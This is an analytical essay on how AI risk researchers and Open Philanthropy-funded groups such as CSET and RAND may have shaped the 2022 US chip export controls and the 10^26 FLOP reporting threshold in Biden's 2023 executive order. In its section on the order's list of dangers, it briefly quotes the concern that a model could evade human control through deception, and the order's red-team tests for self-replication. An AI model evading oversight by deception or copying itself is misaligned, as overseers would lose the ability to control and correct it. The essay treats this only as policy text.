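Open Philanthropy's explanation of its first grant to CSET, for $55 million, lists computing among the subjects CSET would study but does not mention chips or export controls. If Open Philanthropy had funded CSET to bring about chip controls, the explanation should contain some sign of that.

Some of Open Philanthropy's reasoning points the other way. It wrote that national security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority". It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that superiority does not prevent accidents or dangers from how countries react to each other. It thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make the risks from AI much worse, for instance by encouraging an arms race. Jake Sullivan later defended keeping as large a technological lead over China as possible,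 which is close to the attitude Open Philanthropy had warned about. Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so lead to premature regulation.

Open Philanthropy expected CSET to influence policy, partly through its people. It reported that one of CSET's goals was to prepare staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". It valued Matheny's standing with defence and intelligence officials and his unusual attention to the risks of new technology. The plan therefore included sending people into government from the beginning, but it did not specify, at least in public, what policy they would pursue there.

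Open Philanthropy's public explanation is fairly good evidence that the funder did not set out to restrict China's chips. The document predates the dispute over the controls, so it was not written to claim credit for them or avoid blame. But a public explanation may leave out a funder's more controversial aims, and CSET's staff reviewed this one before publication. Open Philanthropy could also have changed its mind by 2021, after Khan and Carrick Flynn had published their proposals.

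### Selection and effect

Two processes could have produced these careers, and both would leave the same entries on a CV. One is selection, in which officials choose people who already agree with them. Former CSET staff would then be common in the White House because the White House wanted people who were worried about Chinese technology, and those people had gathered at CSET. The other is the effect of the institute itself, which could give someone new ideas, expertise in a subject or a route into a job.

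Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner accepts, and Open Philanthropy backed Matheny partly because he already shared its interests. CSET therefore wasn't the source of Matheny's concern about AI. But that concern could still have affected policy, and if he had picked it up from AI risk researchers years earlier, they would have influenced the White House through him even without CSET. Evidence that Open Philanthropy chose people who already agreed with it therefore weakens the case for influence by CSET and its funder much more than the case for influence by the wider safety community.

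Selection is the more likely explanation for Chhabra. The Brookings Institution employed him before and during his time at CSET, and nobody concludes from this that Brookings caused the chip controls. In Buchanan's case, there is evidence that CSET affected who got the job, through Matheny, but little evidence that it made him a security specialist. Khan's case is the best evidence that CSET had an effect, because CSET turned a lawyer into one of the few people who could explain in detail how to restrict China's chipmaking. But if CSET had never hired him, the government might still have found that expertise in industry or at BIS, perhaps later and with less detail.

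The timing is slight evidence that the White House did not hire these people to carry out a ban it had already chosen. Matheny and Chhabra joined in 2021, when the Commerce Department was still adding Chinese companies to the Entity List one at a time. The administration may have wanted people who would be tough on Chinese technology, but there is no public sign that it had yet decided to stop all sales of advanced AI chips to China.

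CSET's staff did not all agree that compute was the right thing to control. At an event after the 2022 controls, the analyst Micah Musser presented research that included a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. CSET summarised the research as suggesting that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were". It argued that talent limited most researchers more than compute did, and that many uses of AI must run on modest hardware that the controls would not affect. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, evidently didn't require it to promote compute controls. But Musser's event came too late to show what CSET's staff told officials before October 2022, and any one of them could have had an influence even if colleagues disagreed.

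A better test would be to compare these officials with others who did similar work but had no connection to CSET or Open Philanthropy. McGuire comes close. He spent more than a decade as a career official and supports the controls as strongly as anyone who came from CSET, so people could reach that position by another route. He isn't a perfect comparison, because Matheny was an NSCAI commissioner when McGuire led research there. Another possible comparison is Thomas Krueger, who handled export licensing policy in the State Department's nonproliferation bureau before joining the National Security Council, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*. The White House could therefore find export control specialists inside the government, but we can't tell from his career what he thought about AI chips.

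We would learn more from what officials like these argued for in private before October 2022 than from their CVs. The closest public comparison is with McCaul and Cotton, who argued on military grounds alone and never asked for a ban on selling finished AI chips. This is some reason to think the chip ban came from people with a particular interest in AI, though Khan, who had that interest, had argued against such a ban.

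## What participants say about the 2022 decision

The October 2022 controls stopped US sales of advanced AI chips to every company in China. Officials who worked on them attribute the policy largely to a small group of technology specialists in the White House. The group began with chipmaking equipment, which others in Washington also wanted to restrict. It then added AI chips, and several members say they expected computing power to determine which country led in AI.

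### From the transition to the rule

The two fullest accounts are in The Wire China and *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. According to The Wire China, a group including Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, Matheny and McGuire was told to start work on equipment controls as early as the transition between Biden's election and inauguration. It is unclear who told them to. Two months after the rule, Rasser and Wolf wrote in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) that the White House had been discussing equipment with the Dutch and Japanese governments since the inauguration. This is useful support for the early date because they wrote before most of the officials began giving interviews about their record.

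The group added AI chips to the plan as an extension of its work on equipment, and also decided to apply the foreign direct product rule to them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire said that he and his colleagues had taken the Trump administration's measure against Huawei and extended it to a whole country for certain types of chip.

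| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2020–21 | Work starts on equipment controls | The Wire China |
| Summer 2021 | The National Security Council's cabinet-level committee approves a technology strategy paper | Chivvis and Hsia |
| Late 2021 | A first plan for the controls is ready | Chivvis and Hsia |
| Early 2022 | Biden has approved the controls | The Wire China |
| 2 August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan, and China responds with military exercises | Both |
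| 26 August 2022 | The administration privately tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China | Chivvis and Hsia |
| 1 September 2022 | The restriction on Nvidia becomes public | CSIS |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the full controls | Both |

The Wire China reports that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, while Chivvis and Hsia found that high-level deliberation delayed them until October. Both accounts could be right if Biden approved the policy and left the departments to argue about how far it should go.

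An anecdote in The Wire China supports the earlier date. Two people recalled that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. He meant the foreign direct product rule. The story is second-hand, but it fits the government's use of the rule against Russia immediately after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

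If the plan existed by then, the crisis over Taiwan can't have caused it. China sent almost two hundred planes into Taiwan's air defence zone in the week after Pelosi left, and fired missiles into the surrounding sea. One former official told The Wire China that the crisis made steps already under way more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct response to it. Another told Chivvis and Hsia that it "enabled us to pull the trigger". The crisis probably affected which month the rule came out, and perhaps how easily its supporters overcame the last objections.

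Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip, which was about to enter full production. Rasser and Wolf gave the same reason at the time, calling the new chips "certainly a key factor in timing".

Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, explained that October why the United States had not waited for its allies. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan had gone on for months without agreement. The Wire China quoted him as saying that going first was a "down payment" to show the allies that Washington would bear some of the cost. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," he added. His explanation accounts for one departure from Khan's 2021 plan, in which the producing countries would act on equipment together, but it doesn't explain why the rule covered AI chips.

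### Why compute seemed to matter before ChatGPT

As evidence, the officials cite scaling, the finding that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said the strongest technical evidence was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. The paper expressed mathematically what had been an intuition. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released that May, then suggested that spending heavily on compute produced a more capable system. Buchanan said this was enough to convince him and others who were about to join the Biden administration.

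Chivvis and Hsia report that the White House team expected small actions at "the start of the scaling curve" to have large effects in the long run. By their account, the team reasoned that if more compute reliably gives better models, developers will keep paying for larger training runs, and the amount needed to match the best models will rise every year. A country that cannot buy more chips then falls further behind even if it keeps all those it has, so a restriction may do little harm at first and a great deal later. For example, if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, roughly the rate since 2010, a developer that matches the leader today but whose supply of chips stays fixed will have a quarter of the leader's compute after one year and a sixteenth after two.

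Scaling also gave officials a reason to abandon the older policy of keeping China a couple of generations behind. A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, so a two-generation lag might not limit the total compute it has for training. Chivvis and Hsia say this is why the administration decided to seek the largest possible lead, the aim Sullivan announced in September 2022. But Chhabra defended the same change to ChinaTalk on historical grounds. He said that CoCom had never meant to give the Soviet Union technology two generations old, and that the idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no comparable military rival. His argument doesn't depend on scaling, so someone could have reached Sullivan's position without knowing about it.

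OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls. From then on, anyone who followed the news had a reason to care who could buy AI chips. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that in 2021 the same concern depended on a forecast that few people outside the AI companies accepted. The early date of the controls is therefore good evidence that somebody involved had unusual beliefs about compute.

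Buchanan held this belief before the 2022 decision. In the summer of 2020, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. McGuire was less certain. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that some colleagues were completely convinced that scaling would continue, while he thought it was a strong possibility.

Believing in scaling is different from fearing an AI catastrophe, although many AI risk researchers do both. When Mallaby asked McGuire what risks he and his colleagues had seen, McGuire talked about military logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and the economic benefits of being ahead. Chivvis and Hsia write that Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Open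 Philanthropy had warned in 2019 that a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make AI more dangerous. The officials shared the safety community's expectation that AI would become very powerful, but they concluded that the United States had to develop it first.

### The reasons officials had and the reasons they gave

Buchanan also told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said officials had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that all of it was true. His two statements are compatible, because someone can want a policy because he expects very powerful AI and still think the ordinary military reasons are enough to defend it.

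Chhabra was franker, telling ChinaTalk that developing language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, but that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest uses for people to understand at the time. He added that the chips did have those uses, though not on a scale that export controls would much affect. So one of the policy's main designers thinks the use BIS stressed most in public was a small part of what the controls would restrict.

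Chhabra's remark is some of the best evidence about motive. He was working for Anthropic when he made it, and an AI company has an interest in presenting AI as the reason for the controls. But the remark weakens the official case for a policy he is proud of, which makes it more believable than one that only made him look good. It is also consistent with the rule's technical test, which BIS wrote with AI hardware in mind.

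In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* (2025), Sullivan said the "original impetus" for the controls was simply to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use against the United States. He said generative AI and large language models then changed how officials thought about the advantage at stake. This suggests that he sees the basic policy as predating the focus on language models, whereas Chhabra remembers them as a big focus from the start.

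Their jobs may explain the difference. Chhabra's staff had to work out which chips to restrict, which required a view about where AI was going. Sullivan had to decide whether the plan was worth the trouble it would cause, and the argument about arming a rival was enough for that. He recalled that demonstrations of AI models early in his time as adviser had made an impression on him, but he called the existential questions about AI "too imponderable at the moment" and said he concentrated on security, the economy and society. He was describing his views in 2025, but he was probably no more worried about an AI catastrophe in 2021, when officials discussed it much less. Biden's reasoning seems to have been even simpler. According to Chivvis and Hsia, he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives.

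Belief in scaling therefore seems to have been necessary for proposing the inclusion of AI chips, but not for approving it. McGuire similarly told the Council on Foreign Relations that all of his colleagues thought the controls were worthwhile whether or not scaling held. If he is right, the controls had several sufficient justifications. But a good justification is not enough to get a policy proposed. Officials had known about the military uses of fast chips for years without imposing a countrywide ban.

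### Opposition from the Treasury, Commerce and the chip companies

The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed on how far to go. According to Chivvis and Hsia, the National Security Council, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted stricter controls than the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative did. The Pentagon's own reason for urgency was its fear that China's armed forces were catching up.

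The Treasury objected most. Its officials thought that China would eventually catch up anyway, and that keeping it dependent on American technology in the meantime would give Washington leverage in later negotiations about AI. They also thought that cutting off the chips would encourage China to make its own. Khan had made much the same argument in 2021 for continuing to sell chips to civilian buyers. Supporters of the ban answered that China's dependence wouldn't last, because Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American chips. They also relied on research by CSET and NSCAI, which had found that China lacked the expertise to build the necessary equipment. CSET's work helped the White House argue for a chip ban, although CSET's analysts had advised against one.

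Khan himself had changed sides by then or soon afterwards. The Wire China says he helped design the controls, and in 2025 he told the magazine that unlimited sales of even a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would amount to cancelling the policy. When and why he changed his mind is unclear. His White House colleagues may have persuaded him, or he may have been responding to the progress of AI after he wrote his plan.

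Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, shared some of the Treasury's doubts, but her department had to issue the rule. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy because he secured the relevant departments' cooperation. Brookings (2022) introduced him at an event shortly before the rule as the Council's senior director for technology and national security. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra knew from his first day what he wanted, and that his team had stretched existing law "as far as it could go".

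Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the process was a slog, though he thought it reasonable to make a policy of this size hard to adopt. At one meeting, someone called him "Professor Buchanan" and said he had worked out the theory but the others were dealing with practice. He credits Sullivan, the national security adviser, with giving the group a lot of freedom while most of the government was preoccupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Without Sullivan's support, the same people might have spent those two years writing proposals that the government never acted on.

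Companies opposed the controls as well. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that Nvidia's lobbying was a "scorched-earth campaign". A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia had wanted no limit at all, and might have had more influence over where the limit was set if it had taken a different approach.

The accounts conflict on how far the equipment makers supported the controls. Chivvis and Hsia write that the equipment makers were generally more supportive than the chip companies because they had less to lose in China. This is doubtful. By Khan's figures, Applied Materials got a larger share of its revenue from China than Nvidia did, and Lam Research and KLA got only a somewhat smaller share than Nvidia. The Wire China reports that all three equipment makers protested after the rule came out and sent large numbers of letters to Congress and federal agencies. One person familiar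 with their discussions thought they had cooperated just enough to persuade officials to keep the controls narrow. Some of the officials Chivvis and Hsia interviewed may have mistaken this tactic for support.

The opposition delayed the rule and made it more cautious. Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the controls, although four people recalled him saying to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China generally. Sullivan said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that the main constraints were the need to avoid severe Chinese retaliation, leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and keep the support of allies, companies and a divided government.

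Some of the rule's weaknesses were mistakes. Sullivan conceded that the link-speed test, which let Nvidia sell the A800, "didn't make sense". Buchanan told ChinaTalk that in hindsight he would have used the performance density measure from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner. The group evidently didn't yet know how to write a good chip threshold, though it had enough influence to get one into the rule.

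### The 2023 dispute over the A800

The argument between the departments resumed when officials revised the controls in 2023. Four former officials told The Wire China that they debated the performance threshold for months. According to one person, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and three other agencies rejected the proposal. Raimondo supported other parts of the revision, including the extension of the controls to more countries.

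This dispute is rare evidence of what the government might have done with different people in charge. The Commerce Department, which was responsible for the rule, would apparently have let China keep buying such a chip if left to itself. It took this position after ChatGPT had made the importance of AI chips obvious, so general awareness of AI was not enough to produce the stricter threshold.

But the White House specialists won the argument with the support of three agencies, which by 2023 had plenty of reasons to worry about Chinese AI that did not come from CSET. The account of Commerce's proposal also comes from a single anonymous source. Raimondo did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, though she had said publicly in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

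### How far to trust the accounts

The two long accounts, one by The Wire China and one by Chivvis and Hsia, both drew heavily on former Biden officials, many of them anonymous. They may rely on many of the same people, so they may not independently confirm each other. If several members of one team told the same story to both, it would look like a broad consensus. Chivvis and Hsia warn that their interviewees may have exaggerated their own importance, and say they checked the interviews against reporting from the time.

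Hindsight also makes the story neater. Buchanan began his interview by saying that ideas he couldn't prove in 2021 had since come true. Officials whose equally bold forecasts about other technologies turned out wrong have less reason to discuss them on a podcast. When a policy with several purposes succeeds, people are also more likely to remember it as mainly about the purpose that turned out to matter. Chhabra and Buchanan may therefore have overstated how much they thought about language models in 2022, which is a reason to give some weight to Sullivan's plainer version.

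The participants credit one another freely, which makes it hard to say how much any one of them mattered. Buchanan praised Chhabra, Khan and Sullivan, and Sullivan praised staff who had kept pressing him on issues such as chip controls. They were allies defending a shared record, but Chivvis and Hsia also report the Treasury's view, through a senior official who described the dispute as a difference in worldviews and evidently agreed that the main supporters of strict controls were at the National Security Council. This part of the account is fairly secure, because the side that lost the argument had little reason to invent the winners' influence.

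The technology strategy paper of summer 2021 would be better evidence than any interview, since it would show whether its authors already wanted to ban AI chips and what reasons they gave, but it is an internal document.

### Equipment and chips without the White House group

Controls on chipmaking equipment would probably have come anyway. The Trump administration and senior Republicans had already pushed in that direction, and work on them began before Biden took office. The form of the controls was also fairly conventional. Rasser and Wolf noted that the 2022 rule covered only American machines that had no foreign alternative, and that Tokyo Electron and a Dutch company, ASM International, could produce substitutes within months. The Biden administration therefore needed its allies to adopt similar rules, and chose to negotiate with them. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that it could instead have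 used the foreign direct product rule to block their sales, but that there had been no great fight over this.

The former CSET staff may have sped up the equipment controls and made them more precise, since they joined the government already knowing which machines mattered. They may even have prompted the instructions they received during the transition. But without them, other officials would still have had a strong reason to restrict the machines and a precedent for doing so.

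The ban on AI chips surprised even specialists. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that the United States would not sell China AI chips at all. Three economic departments wanted looser controls, and the officials who pushed hardest for strict ones held a view about compute that was rare in government. Without those officials, the most likely outcome in October 2022 was a rule that covered equipment and supercomputers but let Nvidia keep selling its best chips to Chinese internet companies.

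The release of ChatGPT would then have led everyone else to consider the question. A chip ban might have followed in 2023 or 2024, but Chinese companies would have had time to buy H100s, and Nvidia would have had much more revenue to defend. Commerce's position on the A800 suggests that the threshold might also have been looser. The group therefore probably had a large effect on the chip controls, at least on their timing and strictness. It is less certain how much of that effect came from AI safety research, because the officials say they learned about scaling from an AI company's paper and a working model, and that they wanted the controls to keep the United States ahead of China.

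## Where the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order came from

President Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is much closer to what researchers had asked for than the chip controls were. Its list of dangerous abilities repeats phrases from a paper published less than four months earlier, which also gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold. None of the accounts of the drafting cited here names the person who chose the number, so the best evidence of its origin is the documents that came before it.

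### What companies had to report

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, is mostly about subjects such as fraud, discrimination, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI. In section 4.2, Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, general-purpose models that might be dangerous. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held each model's weights, and explain how they kept the training and the weights secure. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for ways a model could do harm. Until the government published guidance on these tests, companies had to include any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence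 events, or self-replication. Anyone who owned or was building a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War.

The order left the commerce secretary to decide which models and clusters were large enough to count, and to keep the definitions current. Until she did, the duties applied to any model trained with a total of more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by fast links and could together, in theory, do 10^20 operations a second. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story, wrongly describes 10^26 as a number of operations per second, which would take a million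 such clusters.

The figures for models and clusters are consistent with each other. A cluster doing 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs use only part of a chip's theoretical speed, so at 40 percent the same run would take about 29 days. In effect, the government wanted to know about any cluster that could train a reportable model in a month. The people who set the two figures evidently knew how developers train large models.

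### How large a model could be before its developer had to report it

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance. It multiplies the number of parameters (the weights) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A token is a word or part of a word. The six is there because, for every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

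6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This model would fall just below the threshold, and another two trillion tokens would take it over.

OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model when Biden signed the order, was well below the threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for its training. At the rate training runs were growing, they would reach the threshold about a year after GPT-4. The threshold therefore covered no existing general-purpose model but was likely to cover the next generation.

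A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered many more models. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), estimates in April 2025 put about thirty publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs of each size. He assumed that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour each and gets 40 percent of their theoretical speed of 2,000 trillion operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 35 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. He added 50 percent for bugs and other failures, which brought the cost to $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million.

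At the same rates, training a model mainly on biological data would cost about $100,000 by the time it passed its threshold of 10^23. Many university laboratories could afford that, so the order treated biological models far more strictly than chatbots.

### The paper that named 10^26

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report on them, and perhaps license them. The 24 authors included staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the think tank CNAS. Others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They listed four examples of capabilities that might make a model dangerous enough to regulate. Biden's order lists three, in the same sequence:

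| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lets a non-expert "design and synthesize" new biological or chemical weapons | Makes it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction |
| Disinformation | Produces highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals | Not listed |
| Cyberattacks | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
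| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

Many people in 2023 were worried about AI-designed weapons and cyberattacks, so the first and third rows prove little by themselves. But "through means of deception and obfuscation" is an awkward phrase that two people are unlikely to have come up with independently. In a note on cyberattacks, Anderljung and colleagues also mention automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and the same four words appear in the order. Khan's plan and the 2022 chip rule don't share peculiar details like these.

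The drafters therefore almost certainly used the paper or something closely related to it, such as a memo by one of its authors. (The order's description of a foundation model also resembles the paper's, but that is much weaker evidence, because Anderljung and colleagues were quoting a definition that was already in wide use.)

The paper mentions 10^26 FLOP three times, always as an example. In a note, Anderljung and colleagues estimate that it would exceed the computing used to train any model so far. In an appendix on legal definitions, they offer it as a possible level above which a model might have dangerous capabilities, and also as one below which developers could be sure of an exemption. They estimate that this much computing would cost roughly $100 million or more, close to Clark's figure. They say they do "not have a definite recommendation" on how to define the models a law should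 cover.

The paper's estimate came from an Our World in Data chart of the compute used to train notable AI systems. On such a chart, 10^26 is the first power of ten above all existing models, so anyone who wanted a round number there would have picked it, with or without the paper. The number alone is therefore weak evidence that the paper influenced the order. The more important choices were to count training operations at all and to leave existing models out.

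The paper came out early enough to have influenced the order, since its version of 6 July 2023 already contains both the number and the list of dangers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a later version, from 7 November, which would have been too late.

Anderljung and colleagues knew the threshold had weaknesses. They suggested that a threshold could fall over time by a formula to keep up with better algorithms, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. They also pointed out that a developer could release a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold, and someone else could then train it further.

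The paper's mixed authorship makes it harder to say whose influence this was. Its contributors from GovAI and the Cambridge centre were clearly AI risk researchers. Those from AI companies may have shared their concerns, but their employers also benefited from a threshold that exempted everything already on the market. Anderljung and colleagues warned that companies might bend such rules in their own favour. But the contributors' employers were also the companies most likely to have to report their next models.

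### RAND's proposals and its part in the drafting

Jason Matheny, already head of RAND, had suggested a similar reporting duty to the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2023. He said the Pentagon could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Defense Daily reported this as one of several proposals he made that day. The order used the same law and covered the same three things, but made the Commerce Department responsible for the reporting requirement.

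Matheny's example of a large training run was 10^27 "bit operations", a different unit from the one in the order. He may have been counting as BIS does for chips, by multiplying the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits. In that case, his figure equals about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, or 1.25 × 10^26 on 8-bit numbers, both close to the order's threshold of 10^26. This reading is a guess, but if it is right, Matheny had named roughly the same threshold nearly three months before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out.

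His other examples were much stricter than the order. He suggested reports on clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. A thousand A100s can do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, roughly a three-hundredth of the speed at which the order required reports. He also suggested reports on models with more than 100 billion parameters, which would have included OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020.

Other proposals followed before the order. In July, CNAS (2023) advised the White House science office to track data centres that could train frontier models. On 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023). The first of six recommendations in his written testimony was a requirement on large clusters that could train powerful AI. In October, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI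 through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a threshold in total operations for checks on cloud customers, a subject the order also covered.

AI companies had also suggested compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes OpenAI as proposing a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" on 22 May 2023, as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Three days later, Microsoft said a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

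| Date | Who | What they proposed or did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Matheny | Defense Production Act reports on clusters, training runs and models; 10^27 bit operations as an example |
| May 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Support for some form of compute threshold |
| 6 July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Registration and reporting; 10^26 FLOP as an example; the list of dangers |
| 20 July 2023 | CNAS | Tracking of data centres that could train frontier models |
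| 19 September 2023 | Alstott of RAND | A requirement on large computing clusters |
| 20 October 2023 | Egan and Heim | Customer checks based on total operations |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden | Executive Order 14110 |

RAND also helped draft the order directly, but people disagree about how large its role was. A letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), alleged that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in the order, especially in the safety section, which includes the reporting duties. According to the letter, Matheny had said a few days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

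Politico had reported a larger role for RAND in December 2023. Its summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, called RAND researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements (Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI* (2023)). DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) also relied on Politico, so the two are not independent sources.

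Politico also pointed out that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. About two-thirds of it came in October, too late to have paid for much of the work on the order, though the rest could have.

Even by its own, narrower account, RAND made recommendations to the people who wrote the order. This is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts. It also fits the documents, since RAND's president had proposed using the same law for the same kind of reports six months before the order. Section 4.2 therefore most likely combines RAND's reporting plan with the definition of a dangerous model from *Frontier AI Regulation*. Either source could have supplied the 10^26 threshold.

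ChatGPT had made some sort of order on AI likely, and the parts about jobs or discrimination did not depend on AI risk researchers. The reporting duties are harder to explain without those researchers. Security officials had many reasons to keep chips from China, but far fewer people in Washington would have thought to ask American companies whether their models could copy themselves. Without the researchers, OpenAI and Microsoft might still have persuaded the White House to adopt some compute threshold, but it would probably have come later or in a different form, and it might not have covered clusters.

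### Other ways to decide which models count

The drafters could have chosen several other triggers. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, later compared some of them:

| Trigger | How well it tracks risk | How easy it is to measure | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium to high | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Medium to low | High | Yes |
| Tested capabilities | High | Low | No |
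| Effects on society | Very high | Low | No |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he favoured compute thresholds. But they show that the triggers most closely tied to danger are hard to measure and come too late for a government that wants to know about a model before its developer trains it.

Anderljung and colleagues would have preferred to regulate models by dangerous capability, but they used compute because nobody could reliably predict a model's capabilities in advance. Some of them wanted to cover any attempt to go beyond the existing frontier, for instance by using more compute than models already on the market, even if nobody could show a danger. The group also considered exempting any model clearly weaker than one already known to be safe, but a new algorithm or better data could make a model more dangerous even if it looked weaker.

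The cost of a training run depends on the chips used. Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $69 million on H100s and $119 million on the older A100s, before his allowance for failures. A threshold based only on spending would have been simple to explain, but if set between those figures, it would have covered a model trained on A100s and exempted one trained with the same amount of compute on H100s. California's legislators later combined a cost of $100 million with a compute threshold.

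Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Associated Press in 2024 that models with a much larger impact on society should meet a higher standard. That would suggest counting users or uses. He thought people had proposed the compute measure in good faith, but that it was becoming obsolete as developers did more with smaller models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* similarly calls 10^26 "arbitrary" and calls for more attention to the data behind a model. The threshold was deliberately set above GPT-4, but the exact number was arbitrary in the sense that 8 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would have done almost the same job.

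One critic, Sara Hooker, led the research division of the AI company Cohere. In July 2024 she wrote that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A year earlier she had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper carried a notice that authors did not necessarily endorse everything in it, so she may never have liked the idea. Either way, the paper's 24 authors were less united behind the threshold than their shared byline suggests.

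These published criticisms all came after the order, so they don't show what the drafters heard in 2023. The order only required reports and set no limit on size, but the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to any limit, asking whether a model of that size might be needed to cure cancer.

### Defences written after the order

Much of the best-known work arguing for compute thresholds, including the paper by Sastry and colleagues, also came too late to have influenced the order. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* first appeared in May 2023, before the order, but its note on the 10^26 figure must have been added in a later revision, because the note cites the order and a paper from 2024.

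In his 2024 article, Heim argued that the government set the threshold above existing models because it had judged that none of them had capabilities of serious concern. He had discussed such thresholds with governments over the previous year, so he may have known this firsthand, though he did not say so. But he also estimated that improvements after training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain would make GPT-4 about as capable as an unimproved model trained with 10^26 operations, yet its developer would still have had nothing to report. Heim wrote that governments should allow for such gains when they set a threshold, and he thought this one did.

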